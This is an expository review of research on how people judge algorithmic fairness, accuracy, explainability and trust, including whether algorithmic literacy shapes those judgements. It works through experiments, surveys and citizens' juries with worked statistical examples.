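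Participants rated the fair algorithm higher than the discriminatory one on fairness, objectivity, trust and support. Conservatives and liberals agreed about the fair algorithm, as did white and non-white participants, but they disagreed about the affirmative algorithm. In hiring, the more liberal participants were, the more they trusted and supported it. In the bail experiment, non-white participants rated it higher than white participants did. Telling some participants beforehand about past injustice in hiring or bail made no detectable difference.

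The fourth version is the closest to real life, since most people know nothing about how an algorithm treats different groups. Participants rated it less fair than the fair algorithm but fairer than the discriminatory one. If they had assumed that algorithms are fair, they would probably have rated it about as high as the fair one.

The experiments show that people trust an algorithm less when they learn that it discriminates. But Lima and colleagues told participants which groups the algorithm favoured, so participants did not have to work this out by comparing rates. They did not test participants' knowledge of algorithms, so the results cannot show whether people with low algorithmic literacy reacted as strongly as others.

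#### When groups really differ

Fairness is harder to judge when the groups differ in what the algorithm predicts. Suppose that only 150 of the 500 applicants in group B would repay, and that the software now refuses 10% of good applicants and accepts 10% of bad ones in both groups. It accepts 250 people in group A (225 good and 25 bad) and 170 in group B (135 good and 35 bad). Someone comparing the acceptance rates of 50% and 34% might suspect bias, although a good applicant has the same chance of acceptance in either group. They might also ask why fewer people in group B can repay, and whether past discrimination is the reason.

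Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, studied how people judge differences like these. They asked 85 people about software that detects cancer in patients of two races. In a typical question, software trained only on patients of Race A was 88% accurate, and software trained only on patients of Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three final systems trained on both races:

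- one that was 88% accurate for both races
- one that was 83% accurate for both
- one that was 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B

When participants had no information about the separate systems, or when these were equally accurate, they preferred a final system that was equally accurate for both races. When the separate systems differed, participants gave the third option the highest average rating. They rated it above even the first option, which would have detected cancer better in Race B without making detection worse in Race A, although this difference was less certain. Tong and colleagues suggest that people used the original figures as a baseline for judging the final system.

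Participants also considered the cause of a gap in accuracy. If the race with the more accurate software also had more training data, they no longer clearly preferred to keep the gap. They seem to have suspected that it came from how the data had been collected, rather than from cancer being harder to detect in one race.

These participants were mostly young people with a technical background, and 52 of the 85 rated their knowledge of machine learning above the middle of the scale. The study had no comparison group of people who knew less. Still, it shows that people who know about algorithms don't always want equal results, and may see a gap between two groups and decide that it is fair.

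### People who hear about unfair algorithms for the first time

Interviews give a better idea of what people with little technical knowledge think when they first learn that algorithms can be unfair. For *A Qualitative Exploration of Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Woodruff, Fox and colleagues held five-hour workshops in 2016 with 44 people in the San Francisco Bay Area who were Black or Latino, or had low incomes and no college degree. Most had never heard of algorithmic unfairness. Many thought of algorithms as small, simple tools and suggested that employees or users could do the sorting by hand.

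The researchers described three cases to participants: a news website that showed advertisements for well-paid jobs to a man and low-wage jobs to a woman, a search box whose suggestions portrayed Black men and children as criminals, and a restaurant app that left out businesses in high-crime areas. Some participants felt betrayed by companies they had trusted. One who used Google constantly said, "I thought we were better than that." Participants also compared the cases to being followed around shops or stopped by the police.

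Participants were much less concerned about small differences in percentages, which they mostly considered natural and impossible to fix. One participant complained of constant offers of low-income credit cards and loans, saying "they've already labeled me as the low income person", but was untroubled by a small statistical bias: "I don't expect perfection, of course."

This suggests that seeing the figures may not be enough. People recognised unfairness in an insulting search suggestion or a demeaning advertisement, but they took a small gap between groups for ordinary error. Users might see the 8-percentage-point gap in the loan example the same way, unless someone pointed out that it meant 20 more good applicants went without a loan.

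The workshops probably made people more concerned about fairness. They began with an exercise about discrimination and privilege, and the researchers used the term "algorithmic discrimination" throughout. The workshops also included no better-off participants for comparison. Even so, participants drew on experiences of discrimination from long before the workshops, some from early childhood.

For *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues interviewed 19 people in a British city about invented cases in which a computer had refused someone a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance. Most were graduates, so they were less likely than the workshop participants to represent people with little education. As they talked through each case aloud, many raised questions of justice. Some objected to judging a person by what similar people had done. Others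 disliked having no chance to negotiate, or thought it unfair to penalise people for things they could not change.

A person can make all of these complaints from a single case. Participants were less interested in comparisons between groups. Some cases included statistics about people of the same age, sex or occupation, such as the percentage of women whose accounts the bank had frozen. One participant said of this percentage, "That gives you nothing", because the customer couldn't do anything with it. A figure for women alone also cannot show whether the bank treats women worse than men.

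A few participants doubted that fairness applied to computers. "You can't really make a judgement about a computer", one said, because it just does what people tell it to. Someone who thinks this way might never call an algorithm unfair, but might still have opinions about whether the bank that uses it is fair. A survey with questions only about the algorithm would not record those opinions.

### Indifference or lack of information

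Lack of information explains much of users' silence about fairness better than indifference does, because learning about bias would not change the opinions of people who didn't care about fairness. It did change the opinions of the Mechanical Turk workers and of the Americans who read about hiring and bail, and it angered many people in the workshops who had never heard of the problem.

The difference in visibility is probably not the whole explanation. The workers cared more about their own results than about bias against groups, and those without a degree cared about their own results most. People can also sincerely object to bias when a researcher describes it but never wonder whether their own bank is biased. Most of these participants also didn't have to give up any accuracy to get a fairer system, which would have been a harder choice.

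Lack of information is also different from low literacy. A course on credit scoring might teach Nadia to ask what share of good applicants the bank refuses in each group, but only someone with access to the bank's records could tell her. So the fourth proposition, that people judge algorithms as they do because they lack knowledge, is at best partly true of fairness.

A bank could better test whether customers are indifferent to unfairness by showing them the refusal rates for both groups, explaining the figures, and later asking an open question about what they liked and disliked about its loans. If customers with low algorithmic literacy understood the figures but still mentioned only interest rates and speed, while other customers mentioned the refusal rates of 10% and 18%, indifference would become the more likely explanation.

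## What people choose when accuracy conflicts with explanation or fairness

Researchers learn more about people's priorities by asking them to trade accuracy, fairness and ease of explanation against one another than by asking whether they want each, because almost anyone would want all three. If most people choose accuracy when they have to trade, including those who know a lot about algorithms, then users with low algorithmic literacy are not the only ones who put performance first.

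### Rating explanations and paying for them

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first few, participants rated how important it was that an AI system be explainable "even if it performs accurately", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), with 3 meaning "moderately important". The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Across all uses, the average was 3.70 in a representative American sample and 3.68 in a British one.

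Another 261 Americans rated systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accurate. They cared slightly less about explanations as accuracy rose, but the average never fell below 3.72.

Participants gave these ratings without having to trade accuracy against explainability. In two later studies, they had to make that trade using a slider that ran from an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" to one that was "not at all accurate" but "completely explainable". They set the slider for five kinds of decision, such as who gets a flu vaccine and which standby passengers can board a flight. A score of 0 meant indifference, and a negative score meant a preference for accuracy. The average was −0.36 among 112 people in the first of these studies and −0.32 among 1,344 in the second.

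People leaned slightly toward accuracy. The test statistics imply that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 1.4, so both averages were about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle. If the answers followed a bell curve, roughly 59% of people in the larger study would favor accuracy over explanation.

The ends of the slider also make accuracy look more valuable than it might in a real decision. An AI that is not at all accurate is useless even if it can be explained, so some participants may have chosen accuracy just to avoid a useless system. A hospital is more likely to choose between, say, 95% accuracy without explanations and 90% accuracy with them, and we can learn little about that choice from the slider. Nussberger and colleagues add that they defined accuracy in terms of making fewer "mistakes", which may have made it more attractive.

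The researchers also varied the stakes (a mild or a deadly flu) and how much the AI had to hand out (plenty of vaccine or very little). When participants only rated explanations, they considered them more important if the stakes were high. When they had to choose, high stakes moved them toward accuracy instead. This shift was tiny, at 0.12 standard deviations in the first study and 0.06 in the second. An effect of 0.06 means that if you picked at random one person judging a high-stakes case and one judging a low-stakes case, the first would lean further toward accuracy about 52% of the time. The effect was larger in the first study, probably because each participant saw every version of a case and could compare them.

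Nussberger and colleagues also asked participants about their education in computer science, and the effect of stakes in the first slider study held up when they controlled for it. This doesn't show that knowledge has no effect on people's preferences. If everyone with a computer science degree set the slider a full point closer to explanation than everyone else, whatever the stakes, knowledge would matter a great deal. The effect of stakes would still be the same with or without the control. Testing the claim about low literacy requires comparing people with more and less knowledge, whereas the control was meant to isolate the effect of stakes.

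### Medicine compared with hiring, loans and criminal justice

In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) gave 468 participants, mostly from Britain, more realistic options. Participants imagined choosing a system for an organisation. System A was 75% accurate and fully transparent, System B was 85% accurate and partly transparent, and System C was 95% accurate and not transparent at all.

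On a scale from 1 (System A) to 3 (System C), the average choice was 1.99, almost exactly the midpoint. With these options, people as a whole did not put accuracy first.

Participants' choices depended on what the system was for. Some chose software to diagnose an eye disease, and others chose software to screen job applicants, predict whether borrowers would repay, or select offenders for a rehabilitation programme. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were about 1.9 times as high in medicine as in hiring or lending, and 1.7 times as high as in criminal justice. Based on the study's statistical model, roughly 43% of people would choose the most accurate system in medicine and 24% the most transparent one, compared with about 29% and 37% in hiring.

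Hunsicker and colleagues also tested the effect of wording by telling half the participants how often each system was right and the other half how often it was wrong. This made no detectable difference to which system they chose. But those told how often the systems were right trusted their chosen system more, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale, and thought it more competent.

Two personal traits predicted the choice. People who generally trust automated systems tended to choose accuracy (a correlation of 0.33), and people who enjoy exploring technology tended to choose transparency (0.17). The second finding somewhat supports the idea that technically minded people care more about how a system works. However, participants answered questions about these traits after choosing, so their choice may have influenced their answers.

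#### Two citizens' juries

Most people in these experiments spent a few minutes on the question, but in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, by van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), 36 people in Manchester and Coventry spent five days on it. The organisers matched these jurors to the English population on age, education and other characteristics, and left out anyone with substantial knowledge of the subject. The jurors heard and questioned expert witnesses, discussed four cases in groups and voted by secret ballot.

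The options again ranged from a less accurate system that provided a full explanation to a very accurate one that provided none. The middle option was as accurate as a human expert, and people could find out which factors it used but not how it used them.

| Case | Less accurate than an expert, full explanation | As accurate as an expert, partial explanation | More accurate than an expert, no explanation |
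|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 votes | 5 votes | 31 votes |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors thought mainly of the lives a more accurate system would save. One said of a kidney match, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In recruitment, many doubted that a job had a single best candidate, and they thought an explanation would help rejected candidates do better next time. In criminal justice, they wanted offenders to understand the decision, and some doubted that software could predict reoffending at all.

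Jurors also considered who would gain from greater accuracy. A stroke patient wants the right diagnosis as much as the hospital does, but jurors thought that more accurate recruitment software would mainly help the agency's reputation, and not necessarily the applicants. If people generally reason this way, they may prefer accuracy in medicine only because they expect to benefit from it.

The jury results fit poorly with the fourth proposition, that people judge algorithms by performance because they lack knowledge. Jurors voted on the third and fourth days, after much more teaching and discussion than people got in the quick experiments, yet they chose accuracy in medicine by a larger margin than those people did. No comparison group voted without the teaching, so it is unclear how much it changed jurors' minds. The witnesses may also have influenced the votes. In the medical cases, jurors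 heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a worker who supported people after strokes, but in the other cases they heard from the people who would use the software, not those it would judge.

### When every option is as good as a doctor

Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, seem to contradict the juries. In their survey, 1,027 Danes imagined that a hospital was using AI to diagnose or treat them. In each of 12 rounds they chose among three systems, or none, that differed in six features. From these choices the researchers estimated how much weight each feature carried:

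- whether a doctor was responsible for the final decision (46.8%)
- how well the decision could be explained (27.3%)
- whether anyone had tested the system for discrimination (14.8%)
- how well the system performed (6.6%)
- whether it was for diagnosis or treatment (3.0%)
- whether it was for severe as well as milder diseases (1.5%)

Performance ranked fourth, behind features including explanation and a test for discrimination. But a feature's weight in such a survey depends on the gap between its best and worst versions, and every system in the survey performed at least as well as a doctor. Going from no explanation to one as good as a doctor's raised a system's score by 1.94 points, while going from "equally good" as a doctor to "significantly better" raised it by only 0.59.

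If the researchers had added a system much worse than a doctor, and it had scored 2 points below the worst one they offered, the gap for performance would have been 2.59. Performance would then have outweighed explanation, even though nobody's preferences had changed. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including worse systems would probably have increased the weight of performance.

The slider has the opposite bias, because its scale goes down to an AI that is not at all accurate. People seem to insist on a certain level of accuracy, and beyond that they care more about who is responsible and whether someone can explain the decision. The jury results only partly fit this pattern, because jurors in the medical cases chose a better system over one that was already as good as an expert.

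### Accuracy against fairness

Choosing between accuracy and fairness is harder in one respect, because the people who lose accuracy may not be the ones who gain fairness. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), participants chose among three algorithms, some more accurate overall and others more equally accurate for women and men. They gave more weight to accuracy and less to equality when the stakes were higher, such as when predictions helped determine jail time rather than bail amounts.

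*Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) compared two approaches to fairness. An "equal treatment" algorithm ignores characteristics such as race or sex, which can still leave one group worse off. An "equal impact" algorithm narrows the gap between groups but may make more mistakes overall. Support for equal impact fell sharply as the loss of accuracy grew.

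*Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) reports a larger experiment, in which about 9,000 people chose between pairs of human or algorithmic decision-makers for bank loans or pretrial release. Each profile gave the rate of default or crime and the false positive rates for white people and for minorities. Respondents cared most about efficiency and least about fairness, measured as the difference between the two false positive rates.

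Respondents may have found fairness harder to notice than efficiency because it depended on comparing two percentages. Saha and colleagues found that many people struggle with such measures even after someone explains them. Respondents may therefore have given fairness little weight partly because they had difficulty with the numbers.

#### Favouring brunettes

In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) gave each of 777 Americans a case about a prison sentence, a mortgage, medical insurance or a job application. About half of the participants weighed fairness against accuracy. They had four options, ranging from a system that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct to one that did not favour brunettes but was "highly incorrect".

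Between 68% (jobs) and 80% (prison) of participants chose one of the two more accurate options. In the prison case, 45% accepted the strongest bias. The study's design probably made people more likely to choose accuracy. Few people think of brunettes as victims or beneficiaries of injustice, and the researchers deliberately described the bias as "favoring" one group because that sounds milder than harming the others. One participant wrote that favoring a group was "better than marginalizing" it. The unbiased option was also so inaccurate that it would have treated many people wrongly.

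Some participants chose accuracy because they cared about fairness. One wrote of the prison case that widespread mistakes "would be a greater injustice" than the bias. This person considered a wrong sentence unfair regardless of who received it, so a researcher would misread the answer by counting it as a choice against fairness.

When fairness conflicted with privacy instead of accuracy, most participants chose fairness in some cases. Making the system fairer meant that an employee could more easily find out whether its training data included a particular person's sensitive information. In the job case, 76% of participants chose fairness, and 63% did in the prison case, but most chose privacy for mortgages and insurance.

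#### What job seekers want from hiring software

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, studied people with a more personal stake in the result. In eight rounds, 1,919 American job seekers chose which of two hiring systems they would rather have judge them. The table shows how much, on average, changing one feature of a system changed the chance that someone would choose it.

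| Change to the system | Rise in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| It wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A human takes part in the decision | 27.2 |
| Rejected applicants can ask a human to look again | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Someone independent audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

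Accuracy and human involvement both mattered a lot to job seekers, and roughly equally. They cared least about the bias audit. An audit may protect a whole group, but unlike an appeal, it doesn't let a rejected applicant reopen her own case.

People valued an appeal about equally in a system that wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants and in one that wrongly rejects 10%. If they wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more in the less accurate system. Wang and colleagues consider this result consistent with people valuing fair procedures partly for their own sake, as a sign of respect. But applicants may also have doubted that an appeal would work well in a system that made so many mistakes.

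### Whether knowledge changes the choice

People with more knowledge also commonly put accuracy first. In a study cited by Ploug and colleagues, industry experts choosing AI to help maintain aircraft turbines gave performance 61% of the weight and explainability 20%. These experts may have known more about turbines than about algorithms, but they were far from naive users. Doctors, by contrast, often say they want explanations. In a survey described by van der Veer and colleagues, 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, though nobody asked them to give up accuracy for it.

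Comparisons within a single study point in different directions:

- In the Danish survey, the most educated people gave performance more weight than the least educated did, with average scores of 0.66 and 0.18. Education made no significant difference to the weight of explanation or of testing for discrimination.
- Among Hunsicker and colleagues' participants, those who reported knowing more about AI chose transparency very slightly more often. The correlation was 0.08, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size.
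- Dermatology patients gave explainability 26.6% of the weight and accuracy 20.6%, according to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, a 2026 article that cites the survey. Among patients who had used AI before, the gap was wider, at 29.5% and 16.0%.
- Bansak and Paulson found that fairness came last, and efficiency first, in key subgroups of their respondents as well as overall.

The Danish result contradicts the claim about low literacy and the dermatology result supports it. Neither is strong evidence, because education and experience of AI are only rough measures of algorithmic literacy. A patient who has often used a chatbot may know no more about how it works than one who never has. Comparing the choices of people who score high and low on a test of knowledge about algorithms would give better evidence.

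The first proposition is that people with low algorithmic literacy give performance more weight than anything else. Many people do this when explanation or fairness greatly reduces accuracy, but there is no good evidence that those who know less are more likely to do so. When every option is accurate enough, people who know less may not put performance first. In Denmark, educational groups differed too little to change the overall ranking, so even people with the least education ranked performance well below having a doctor responsible.

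The second proposition is that these users give little weight to fairness, but these experiments also have not yet shown that less literate users care less about it than other people do. Americans in general gave fairness much less weight than accuracy, and an audit for bias mattered least to job seekers. In Denmark, a test for discrimination mattered more than performance, but even the worst system there was as good as a doctor.

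### When nobody has to choose

All of the direct trade-offs assume that more of one quality means less of another, which is often but not always true. Van der Veer and colleagues point out that a relatively simple model can be about as accurate as a complex one on some medical problems, so there is no reason to give up the explanation in those cases. Where the complex model is more accurate, developers could show doctors the results of both. Explanations can also improve accuracy over time, because people can correct a mistake more easily if they can see how it happened. One juror objected to the most accurate system because nobody could question it and so improve its results.

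Fairness and accuracy do not always conflict either. The invented bank's software, described earlier, is right about 90% of applicants in both groups but refuses 18% of good applicants in group B, compared with 10% in group A. If the bank relaxes its standard for group B and accepts 20 more people who will repay and 20 more who won't, it will refuse 10% of good applicants in both groups. In group B, it will wrongly refuse 20 fewer people and wrongly accept 20 more, so it will still be right about 450 people out of 500.

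The bank may still object, because lending to a customer who doesn't repay usually costs it more than turning away one who would. That would be a conflict between fairness and profit, so the bank would be giving its customers the wrong reason if it told them that a fairer system would be "less accurate".

Someone who knows about algorithms is more likely to ask whether the bank could have both. Nussberger and colleagues told participants that a more accurate AI is often less explainable, then had them use a slider to choose a point between the two. Participants who doubted that they had to choose still had to set the slider, so their answers would look the same as anyone else's.

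## Whether people who know less trust algorithms more

Studies disagree about whether people with low algorithmic literacy trust algorithms more. They should if they assume that an algorithm's output is right, but in Wang, Harper and Zhu's experiment, workers with low computer literacy rated an algorithm as less fair than other workers did. Other studies have found that people who know less are keener on AI, less keen, or keener only for certain tasks. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how researchers measured knowledge, whether they asked about trust or only something close to it, and what the algorithm had to do.

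### Who wants to use AI

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, report seven studies of "receptivity", meaning how inclined people are to use AI themselves or have it used around them. They first asked four groups to guess the result, and in each group between 64% and 74% expected people who know more about AI to want it more. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who know more about AI.

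The studies found the opposite. Six of them scored individuals on a test, either 25 questions that the researchers wrote or 17 that chatbots wrote from a published list of skills. For an easy question, people had to pick which of four things does not run on AI (a basic calculator). For a harder one, they had to name the process by which a trained model makes a prediction from new data (inference).

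The researchers report t-values, which depend on the size of the sample as well as the strength of the link. To compare the studies, it helps to convert each t-value into a correlation:

r = t / √(t² + df)

Here df is the number of participants minus two. In Study 2, t was −3.62 and df was 232, so r = −3.62 / √(13.1 + 232) = −0.23. The table gives the results of the first six studies. A negative correlation means that people with lower scores were more receptive.

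| Study | Participants | What they were receptive to | Correlation with AI literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | AI in general (four statements) | −0.60 |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Using a chatbot for written assignments | −0.23 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Five kinds of AI tool, by use in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 4 | 1,006 Americans | AI instead of a person for five tasks | −0.32 |
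| 5 | 1,000 online participants | AI in general (the same four statements) | −0.07 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | AI instead of a person for 26 tasks | −0.19 |

Among the studies of individuals, Study 4 found the strongest link. If you picked two of its participants at random, the one with the lower test score would be the more receptive about 60% of the time, assuming the answers roughly follow a bell curve. In Study 5, the figure would be about 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

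The correlation between countries looks much stronger, but it is weak evidence about individuals. The measure of literacy was an index of AI "talent", based on things like the number of people with AI-related job titles, programming activity and coursework. A country can have many AI engineers and a public that knows very little about AI. Countries with high scores also tend to be rich, and people in rich countries may have other reasons to be less enthusiastic about it.

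In Study 2, students saw a one-page report by a chatbot and said how they would use the chatbot for four assignments, including a poem about falling in love in Venice. They answered on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in its text as written). Students who got ten more answers right on the test averaged about half a point lower on this scale. Students with low test scores might have found writing harder and wanted more help. Study 4 avoids this problem because participants chose between AI and another person for tasks such as inventing a recipe or training new employees, and did not have to do the work themselves.

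In Study 3, the most frequent users of AI tools, by their own report, scored lower on the test. This is more surprising, since using AI ought to teach people something about it, and Cotter and Reisdorf had found that people who used search engines for more purposes knew more about them.

None of this shows directly that people who know less trust AI more. A student may use a chatbot for an essay because it is free and the essay is due tomorrow, not because they trust it. Studies 1 and 5 come closest to measuring trust, because one of their statements is about trusting companies that use AI as much as other companies. In Study 1, the link with literacy held for this statement on its own. But of all the studies, Study 5, which put the same statements to individuals, found the weakest link with literacy.

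### Magic and awe

Tully and colleagues think that people who know little about AI want to use it because it seems magical to them. Suppose a program predicts how funny people will find a joke. Someone who knows little about AI may think the program needs a sense of humour to do this, and may be amazed that a machine has one. Someone who knows more will suppose that the program has found patterns in jokes that people laughed at before. Because she can explain the prediction, she feels less awe and, on this account, less desire to use the program.

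In Study 4, participants rated statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". Those with lower test scores agreed more (a correlation of −0.34), and people who found AI more magical were also more receptive to it. Study 5 included additional questions about awe, such as whether thinking about AI gave people goosebumps. The pattern was the same, but the correlations were weaker.

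The researchers then estimated how much of the link between literacy and receptivity could be explained by perceived magic. In Study 4, each extra correct answer was associated with a 0.10-point drop in receptivity. Perceived magic accounted for between 0.01 and 0.03 points of that, or perhaps a fifth. In Study 5, perceived magic and awe together could account for the whole link, but the link was much weaker.

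Such estimates also assume that seeing AI as magical makes people more receptive to it, but people who already like AI may be more likely to call it magical. An experiment in the web appendix tested the explanation differently. In it, 1,032 Americans rated how likely they would be to have AI write a song for a friend's birthday. AI music was first described to some of them as "enchanting and magical" and to others as "practical and efficient". If magic explains the link, the link should be stronger after the first description. It was somewhat stronger (−0.12 compared with −0.06), but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

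Study 7 gives better support. Its 1,006 participants said whether they would prefer a person or AI to make the key decision in each of ten tasks. Half saw tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial or counselling someone at the end of their life. The other half saw tasks from the same fields that seem to need only qualities people share with machines, such as checking a news outlet's sources or analysing medical test results.

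Each extra correct answer on the 17-question test lowered the preference for AI by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale for the distinctly human tasks, and raised it by 0.08 points for the other tasks. Someone who answered five more questions correctly than another person would on average be 0.6 points less keen on an AI editorial writer, but 0.4 points keener on an AI fact-checker. People who knew more therefore preferred AI for work that they thought suited it, and were not against it in general.

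### Wanting AI without rating it highly

Tully and colleagues found no sign that people who know less want AI because they think it works better, which is the explanation that the claim about low literacy suggests. In Study 5, participants rated how capable AI was of seven tasks, including composing a song, driving a car and recommending a gift. People with lower literacy scores rated it as slightly less capable (the correlation between literacy and the ratings was 0.15). They were also slightly more afraid of what AI would do to humanity.

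In a follow-up to Study 6, another 203 people judged how capable AI was of doing the 26 tasks in that study, and their answers had no detectable link with literacy. The evidence that less literate people think AI is less capable is therefore mixed, but neither study found that they think it is more capable.

This is a problem for the first proposition, that people with low literacy weigh performance more heavily than anything else. If they did, and also rated AI's performance lower than others did, they should have wanted AI less. When the researchers controlled for perceived capability and fear in Study 5, the link between low literacy and receptivity became stronger. Among people who thought AI equally capable and equally frightening, those who knew less were still keener on it.

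The third proposition, that people with low literacy assume the output is right, also becomes harder to defend. AI could be capable of a task and still make mistakes, but someone who doubts that it can drive a car is unlikely to think it always drives correctly.

The results for ethics could fit the second proposition, that these users give little weight to fairness. In another follow-up, 202 people rated how ethical it would be for AI to do the 26 tasks. People with lower scores considered it less ethical (a correlation of 0.15, barely distinguishable from zero). If less literate people have more ethical doubts about AI and still want it more, those doubts may not influence them much. But they could also take the doubts seriously and feel an awe that outweighs them. The ethics ratings and the preferences came from different people, so the study cannot show how anyone weighed one against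 the other. "Ethical" is also much broader than "fair", and could cover privacy or the loss of jobs.

### Restaurants and courtrooms

Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues (2025), in *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, asked about trust more directly. They recruited 1,921 people from 20 countries, mostly through social media, with an average age of 26. Each participant read 12 short scenarios. Six were low-stakes, with algorithms that chose things like restaurants, music or news stories. The other six were high-stakes, with algorithms that advised courts, selected job applicants, controlled the brakes of self-driving cars or decided which patients to treat first. Participants rated from 0 to 5 how likely they were to trust each algorithm regularly and to recommend it.

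They also took a 14-question test of statistical literacy, on subjects such as reading graphs, sampling and correlation. Statistical literacy differs from algorithmic literacy, since a person can understand sampling without knowing that her news feed is personalised. But many algorithms are statistical, so someone who understands averages may more easily see how a system can be accurate overall and still wrong about her.

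People who did better on the test trusted algorithms less when the stakes were high, and more when they were low. The estimates in *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* make it possible to compare someone who answered all 14 questions correctly with someone who answered seven:

| Scenario | Difference in trust (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|
| High stakes | −0.30 |
| Low stakes, with a sentence about the algorithm's method | +0.31 |
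| Low stakes, without that sentence | +0.13 |

These differences are small, but together they mean that the stakes mattered more to people who scored higher. When the scenarios included a sentence about the method, a person with a perfect score would trust the low-stakes algorithms about 1.5 points more than the high-stakes ones, compared with only 0.25 points more for a person with no correct answers.

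Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues suggest that people who understand statistics are better at recognising when an algorithm's mistakes could do serious harm. That is plausible, but the study could not show whose trust was more accurate, because the algorithms were imaginary and had no track record. The participants also weren't always the people at risk. In one of the hiring scenarios, they imagined choosing candidates for their own company, and a rejected applicant might have answered differently.

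The abstract says that statistical literacy was associated with more trust in low-stakes scenarios "with high algorithm familiarity". The analysis doesn't support the familiarity condition, because it included people's familiarity with algorithms as a separate influence on trust and did not test whether familiarity changed the effect of statistical literacy.

### When people rate their own knowledge

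Participants also rated their familiarity with algorithms, data and AI from 0 to 5, and each extra point went with 0.55 points more trust. In the high-stakes scenarios, participants with a perfect score in statistics trusted algorithms 0.60 points less than those with no correct answers. A single point of self-rated familiarity therefore went with almost as large a difference in trust, but in the opposite direction. The same data could support either conclusion about knowledge and trust, depending on whether the researcher used test scores or self-ratings.

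In *Modeling public trust in AI cognitive capabilities*, Alruwaili, Alasmari and colleagues (2025) surveyed 400 adults and also found that those who considered themselves more familiar with AI had more confidence in it. This held for AI's ability to make simple decisions, make complex decisions and recall information.

Araujo and colleagues also found in 2020 that people with more knowledge were more optimistic about automated decisions. Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues describe that study as being about how useful, fair and risky people considered algorithms to be. Optimism about usefulness need not conflict with the results on receptivity, because people who scored higher in Study 5 rated AI as more capable but were less interested in having it.

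#### Following advice from an assistant one trusts less

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that separated trust from reliance. The 407 participants, all in Britain, read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and participants decided whether to approve this. They decided again after talking to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks. Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the money now rejected it.

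Participants also rated their familiarity with seven AI-related terms. Those who gave themselves higher ratings considered the assistant slightly less competent (a standardised coefficient of −0.14, where 0 means no link), but were more likely to reject the money, as the assistant's arguments implied they should (0.18). If the researchers had asked only about trust, they would have concluded that people who know more about AI are more careful with it, whereas the participants' decisions suggest the opposite.

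Yazan and colleagues offer two explanations they did not test. People who felt knowledgeable may have overrated their ability to judge the assistant's advice, or they may have accepted good arguments from a source they held in low regard. The second would be reasonable. Neither the experts nor the assistant had the correct answer, so people who changed their minds relied on the assistant, but did not necessarily over-rely on it.

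#### How confidence can reverse a result

The researchers add that their measure of literacy may partly reflect confidence, like the self-rating of Karin, the hypothetical bookkeeper. This could explain why self-ratings and test scores so often give different results. If confident people also tend to trust technology, a study that uses self-ratings will count their trust as that of knowledgeable people.

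Suppose that knowledge and confidence are unrelated and vary equally from person to person, and that each affects trust as follows:

trust = −0.2 × knowledge + 0.4 × confidence + other influences

Suppose also that people's ratings of their own knowledge equal the sum of their knowledge and their confidence. If all the quantities except the self-rating have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation with trust is −0.20 for tested knowledge and (−0.2 + 0.4) / √2, or about +0.14, for self-rated knowledge. Knowledge lowers trust in this example, but a researcher who relied on self-ratings would report that it raises trust.

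Real self-ratings vary in quality. Ratings of specific terms, like those in the flood experiment, tend to be better than a single overall rating, at least for web skills. But Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, describe a mismatch between self-reported and objective measures.

### Whether trust rises and then falls

Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, describe an "inverted U" pattern. They write that novices tend to reject AI, while very experienced users may rely on it too much. People with moderate literacy, they write, have the best-calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what a system can do. But if novices trust AI too little and experienced users trust it too much, trust itself keeps rising with experience, and only its calibration rises and then falls.

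They cite Alruwaili and colleagues' survey for the curve, but the survey did not find one. Alruwaili and colleagues compared people of high and low familiarity, and comparing two groups cannot show whether trust rises and then falls. They also trained a program to predict trust from familiarity, age and other characteristics. They report how much each characteristic helped the predictions, but not whether trust fell again among the most familiar.

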